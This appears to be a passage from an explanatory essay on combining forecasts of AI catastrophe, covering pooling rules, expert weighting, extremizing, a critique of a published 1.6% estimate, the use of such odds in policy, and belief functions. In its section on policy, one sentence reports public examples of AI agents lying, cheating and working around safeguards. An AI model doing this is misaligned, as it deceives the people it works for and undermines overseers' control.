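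The choice between arithmetic and geometric pooling also reflects which errors a person considers serious. Whatever the outcome, pooling two forecasts can give a better expected score than picking one of them at random. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives the largest guaranteed improvement under the Brier score, and the geometric mean of the odds gives the largest under the log score. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, these give 30% and 25%. Both the log score and geometric pooling treat 0.01% and 1% as very different forecasts.

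On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds does slightly better than the arithmetic mean or the median. It beat both in a study by Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) of 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters. In an analysis of 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all three scores by more than the differences between the rules. Such tests provide little evidence about how to combine forecasts that range from 0.01% to 95% on an event that has never happened.

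### Weights from test questions

Any of the means can give some people more weight than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" calculates the weights from a test rather than from reputation. Experts answer the questions of interest and about ten "seed" questions from their own field whose answers become known later (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity.

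These percentiles create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as large a mismatch between the expected and observed shares if the expert's percentiles were accurate. If ten true answers split evenly between an expert's two middle ranges, the expert scores about 0.55 on the usual approximation. An overconfident expert, with three of the ten answers below the 5th percentile, two in each middle range and three above the 95th, scores about 0.002.

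The information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by giving ranges that cover almost every possibility. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Calibration has most of the influence on this product because calibration scores can differ several-hundredfold, as in this example. The information score mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

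In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison set the weights and judged the results on the same seed questions, which favours performance weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the experts on the rest, since researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions of interest.

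Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack suitable seed questions. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores or company revenues may not carry over to catastrophes. Those scores and revenues also tend to depend on the speed of AI progress, so Cooke's weights would mostly reflect who guessed that speed correctly.

### Extremizing

All three rules can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each privately finds independent evidence that favours an event by 4 to 1. Both move to 80%, so all three rules give 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Dietrich and List give the example of climate experts who all reach 90% from separate evidence and should therefore be more than 90% sure as a group.

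Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In this example, a power of 2 gives exactly 94%. Choosing the power is difficult. In Satopää and colleagues' data, the best values lay between 1.16 and 3.92. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 worsened the log score, while a later analysis found that 1.5 improved it. For the five forecasters, a power of 1.5 would reduce the geometric estimate from 3.5% to 0.7%, and a power of 2.5 would reduce it to 0.02%.

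Forecasters can estimate the right power for extremizing from their past results, but nobody has past results for AI catastrophes. Choosing it also requires knowing how much of the forecasters' evidence is private. Most of the arguments about AI risk are public, and the XPT participants spent four months sharing theirs, so there is little reason to extremize their forecasts by much.

For unlikely events, extremizing can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If two forecasters start at 1% and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 3%, the combined evidence supports 8.7%. Extremizing with a power of 2 gives 0.1%, because the formula treats every forecast below 50% as evidence against the event. The correct adjustment moves the estimate away from the probability the forecasters started with, but forecasters of AI outcomes don't agree on that starting probability.

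### The 1.6% in *Dissolving AI Risk*

Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* shows how much a pooling rule can affect a published estimate. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and asked them for the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. Multiplying the six average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of odds over these worlds was 1.6%, and about half of them had a risk below 3%. Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to argue that the apparent absence of alien civilisations is not surprising.

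Critics asked for two other calculations, an arithmetic mean of the same worlds and a version that kept each respondent's six answers together.

| How the six answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers from randomly chosen respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The strongest criticism was that a person who is unsure which world they live in has to use the arithmetic mean, just as a forecaster who is unsure which of two probabilities is right should report the average of the two. In Bates's own results, the risk is above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and these worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability. So if the simulated worlds are possible worlds, the overall risk cannot be 1.6%.

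Bates replied that there are reasonable arguments for the geometric mean when the inputs are people's forecasts, but expressed only a weak preference for it. Bates considered the distribution the main point. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, houses wired by a bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others have a 1% chance. An owner who has heard only that the average risk is 10% should find out who wired the house, because a 50% risk calls for a very different response from a 1% risk.

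That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. Until the owner finds out who did the wiring, the chance of a fire is still 10%, and an insurer should charge accordingly. It is also doubtful that the simulated worlds describe real possibilities. A respondent who gives a step 50% may believe it really is a matter of chance, or may be unsure whether it is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The survey recorded the same answer in both cases, so the spread of the simulated risks mostly reflects disagreement between respondents.

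Mixing different respondents' answers can also make the average too low. If one forecaster gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Choosing a forecaster at random for each step lowers the average to 2.6%, because most simulated worlds then include several of the low answers. Mixing would be reasonable if forecasters' disagreements about different steps were unrelated, but someone who gives one step a high probability often does the same for the others. Bates found only limited correlations in the survey, yet keeping each person's answers together still raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%.

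Outliers also lowered the geometric estimate, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. Bates had changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that they could be converted to odds. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

### When to report the spread

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping the whole set of forecasts instead of reducing it to one number. This meets all four requirements that no single-number rule can meet together. For example, updating the set on shared evidence gives the same result as having each forecaster update first and then collecting their forecasts. But the set can be too wide to be useful. The five forecasts range from 0.01% to 95%, and a forecaster who knows the organisers will report a range can stretch it by giving an extreme answer.

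A single number is a fair summary when the forecasts are close together or the usual rules for combining them give roughly the same result. If the results differ several-fold, the number depends mainly on the choice of rule, so the spread is more informative. The spread is also more informative when the forecasts form separate groups. In the adversarial collaboration, a single figure between 0.12% and 20% would hide that the two sides' forecasts did not overlap.

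For a small group, the simplest option is to list every forecast. For a large panel, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are usually enough, though readers should also know how many people answered and how many said zero. Anyone who needs a single figure should name the rule used to combine the forecasts and give the result of at least one other rule. For the five forecasters, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.5% and the arithmetic mean gives 23.7%.

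## Whether these odds should guide policy

A government that consulted the five forecasters could report a risk of 3.5% or 23.7%, depending on the rule it used to pool their odds. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use such odds to justify policy, especially restrictions on AI development. They don't object to this kind of forecasting as research, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find it helpful.

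Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that costly policies need reasons the public can examine. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider each and conclude that none is available for extinction from AI.

### Reasons the public can examine

Lawmakers who act on a forecaster's odds need to justify them, because people can't ignore a law the way they can ignore published odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden everyone who benefits from such models in order to reduce a risk that many of them don't believe in.

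Ajeya Cotra disagrees with them about the risk but sympathises with this demand. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they contain some real information. Strict rules of evidence let people with different priors agree on some facts, but agreement comes slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. Cotra still expects looser standards of evidence to be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI safety rules.

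Cotra worries that AI may not leave enough time. In METR's randomised trial, early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When METR studied tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that strict standards will get people killed, but also hopes that scientists can agree quickly enough to support technical standards. Researchers already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Such evidence would do much more to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand than another survey of experts' odds.

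Writers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, while the philosopher Huw Price puts it on people who dismiss the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people because missing a heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

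AI policy could resemble either. Allowing a catastrophe would be a far worse mistake than passing an unnecessary law, but if the risk is one in a billion, the unnecessary law is much more likely to be the mistake. A government therefore needs at least a rough idea of the probability before it can decide where the burden belongs.

### No past cases and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". As reference classes for AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every choice of reference class involves some judgment, so AI differs from car insurance in degree, but the difference is very large.

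Governments have to plan for other dangers that have almost no precedent. Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, gives the example of nuclear war in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, though there have been several close calls. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton has compared forecasting from this record to forecasting the 2024 US election from only those before 1804. Acton still thinks forecasting is worthwhile, partly because it makes people ask how a specific event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

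A good theory can compensate for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasts of AGI rest on weaker theory. Several assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, an amount that is itself uncertain, and this assumption doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

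Price replies that rough judgments are unavoidable when a decision can't wait, and that they can be much better than nothing. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster, so the engineers were far closer. But they were judging an existing machine they knew well, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligent AI.

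### Judgment that nobody can grade

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants wrote and found mostly speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a chart.

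A good forecasting record would be a reason to trust one side. Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate how many questions it would take to expose an inflated small risk, but forecasters still lack enough suitable questions. Skill at predicting benchmarks also may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share the same biases, for example because worried people are more likely to enter the field.

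Hickman answers that people make forecasts anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words. Twenty-three NATO officers, for example, differed widely on what various phrases for likelihood meant. Numbers also show how opinion changes. On December 15, 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast reached 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it doesn't answer the objection about AI, because the invasion question resolved within months and forecasters could watch the troops assemble.

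Numbers also let readers find mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as one of Hickman's own examples shows by accident. In it, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. Hickman explains that the first person had given such an attack only a 1% chance, and the second 80%. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies that the first person's estimate should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

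People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that a p(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people who hear a senior safety researcher like Hubinger say 10% will assume it is an expert estimate backed by data. Gold would rather people describe the danger without giving a number.

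Describing the risk in words instead of numbers would avoid false authority, but readers would no longer know whether a "serious risk" meant 0.1% or 30%. Publishing the number with the reasoning behind it seems better. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their numbers, and they say policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report a combined figure.

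### What follows if the odds are unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction.

Aryeh Englander, then a PhD student studying the estimation of such risks, replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor may have separate evidence that restrictions backfire, which they promised to present in a later essay, but the unreliability of the odds is not evidence of that. Englander also argued that a policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. A rule that companies must report serious AI accidents would probably help if the risk is negligible, but it would be a feeble response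 to a 20% chance of extinction.

There are therefore strong reasons not to treat any particular figure as established fact, but only weak reasons to ignore the possibility of a catastrophe. Governments can also learn from the odds without believing any of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a range of values as scenarios, from below 0.01%, which it associates with Yann LeCun, to much higher ones, without predicting which is right.

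### When disagreement changes the decision

In *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, Englander advises analysts to find the probabilities at which the best choice would change before asking where the plausible estimates lie. A government doesn't need a better forecast if every plausible estimate falls between 10% and 90% and the government would do the same thing at any probability in that range.

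A measure that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent breaks even when the probability of that loss is 1%. The XPT's AI experts, who gave 3%, and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, who gave 20%, should support it, while the sceptics, who gave 0.12%, should not.

Real measures rarely eliminate a risk entirely. If a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is above *C* / (*fL*). In the table, *L* is always 100.

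| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Pays above | At 0.12% | At 3% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | No | No | No |

Everyone should support the cheapest measure and oppose the most expensive one, so their disagreement about the odds affects only the two in between. But people may disagree about *f* as much as about the probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *f* is negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe weakens the case for restrictions.

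The calculation should also use the probability that applies if the government doesn't adopt the measure. A reader of their essay illustrated this with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance that one causes extinction is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The risk from AI without any precautions is hard even to define, because companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. A published p(doom) usually reflects the precautions the forecaster expects, so it may be too low for this purpose.

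The sum also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the catastrophe is coming, and that if it is, there is a 10% chance that it strikes during that year. If *p* is the probability that it is coming, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1*p* × 100 + 0.9*p* × 1 = 10.9*p*, because the government pays for the measure only if the research shows that it is needed. Acting now costs 1, so the government should act at once only if *p* is above about 9%. Someone at 3% should therefore favour waiting, and someone at 20% should favour acting now. Research is never this conclusive, and some measures may be impossible to introduce later, both of which favour acting sooner.

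Finally, people disagree about *L*. Some count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Price also suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Even Thorstad's one in five million is above that limit, so the forecasts and the differences between them would hardly matter.

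### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for more than one number. Its example is a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

Only one face is known to have a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. A player who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the hidden faces. If the player saw all six faces, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

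These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines belief in a claim as the total weight of the evidence that implies it, and plausibility as 1 minus the belief in the claim's opposite.

For AI, Lohn divides a forecaster's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). The table compares two forecasters who would both give a probability of 25%.

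| Certain of catastrophe, certain of none, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Suppose two forecasters both give a probability of 25%. The first claims to understand the problem as well as someone rolling a die with every face visible, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker might reasonably fund safeguards in response to the first and research in response to the second, but can't tell the two apart from the figure alone.

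The probability in the second row depends heavily on how the formula treats ignorance, though. Lohn's formula leaves out the 99.6% assigned to ignorance and divides only the remaining 0.4% between the two outcomes. Splitting the ignorance equally between them would be just as natural, and would raise the probability to 49.9%. For the die, an equal split would give 5/12 instead of 1/3. If a forecaster had a trace of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, Lohn's formula would give 100%.

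### Probability intervals

For a single forecaster, a probability interval contains the same information as Lohn's three numbers. The chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6, whatever is on the hidden faces. The two forecasters in the table could say "exactly 25%" and "between 0.1% and 99.7%". *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* shows that the theory's bounds correspond to lower and upper probabilities in the classical sense.

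Both methods avoid false precision. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert gives a 0.3 chance that the first was responsible and knows nothing about the other two. A conventional analysis might assign 0.35 to each of those, an exact figure that reflects only ignorance. With intervals, the expert can instead give each a chance between 0 and 0.7.

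The disadvantage of an interval is that it can be too wide to settle a decision. An interval entirely above or below the break-even probability does settle it, but one from 0.1% to 99.7% contains almost every break-even probability a government might face. A cautious government that acted on the upper end would accept nearly any precaution, while one that demanded evidence and acted on the lower end would accept very few. Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about this same burden of proof, and neither method resolves their disagreement.

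### Combining evidence that conflicts

Belief functions differ most from ordinary intervals in how they combine several people's evidence. The usual method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the weights that two sources give to compatible claims, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, objected to the rescaling.

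*Zadeh Example* works through Zadeh's best-known case. Two doctors each give a patient a 1% chance of a brain tumour, but one gives a 99% chance of meningitis and the other a 99% chance of concussion. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 99.99% is contradictory, so the rule discards it and rescales 0.0001 to 1. The result is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

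Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that some evidence should not be combined. Suppose one source reports that two-thirds of a group have property A and one-third have property B, another source reports the reverse, and nobody can have both. Both reports could be true only if at least a third of the group had both properties, so the reports should not be combined. By this test, nobody should combine two forecasts that give different exact probabilities for the same catastrophe.

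Defenders of the rule blame how Zadeh set up the problem. Each doctor gives one of the three diseases a probability of zero, which rules out the possibility that the other doctor is right. *Zadeh Example* presents another model, in which each doctor considered only two diseases and either doctor could be right. It favours meningitis or concussion over a tumour by 50 to 1, which is much more sensible. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) also offers a model in which Zadeh's objection doesn't prevent the use of Dempster's rule. But an analyst then has to choose a model before combining anything, and people who disagree about AI may not agree on which one.

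The forecasts from the adversarial collaboration show how much depends on such choices. The groups gave 20% and 0.12%, but nobody asked how much of the remaining 80% and 99.88% was evidence against a catastrophe and how much was ignorance. The table combines the two figures under each assumption. Yager's rule is an alternative that counts contradictions as ignorance instead of discarding them.

| The remainder is | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
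|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.02% | 20.1% |
| Ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |

In the first row, the combined figure is lower than either group's own forecast because the rule treats the groups as two independent sources of evidence against a catastrophe. The groups had mostly studied the same arguments, so neither rule suits their forecasts. Lohn recommends a form of geometric pooling when experts have reviewed the same evidence, and acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

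Lohn's practical recommendation doesn't depend on any of these rules. Policymakers should continue to ask experts for a probability, but they should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers could show what a disagreement is really about. Lohn calculates that the two groups could have started the collaboration with the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, and still have given probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. This could happen if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group thought almost nobody knew anything. In that case, the sceptics would need to show their evidence, and the public could examine it.
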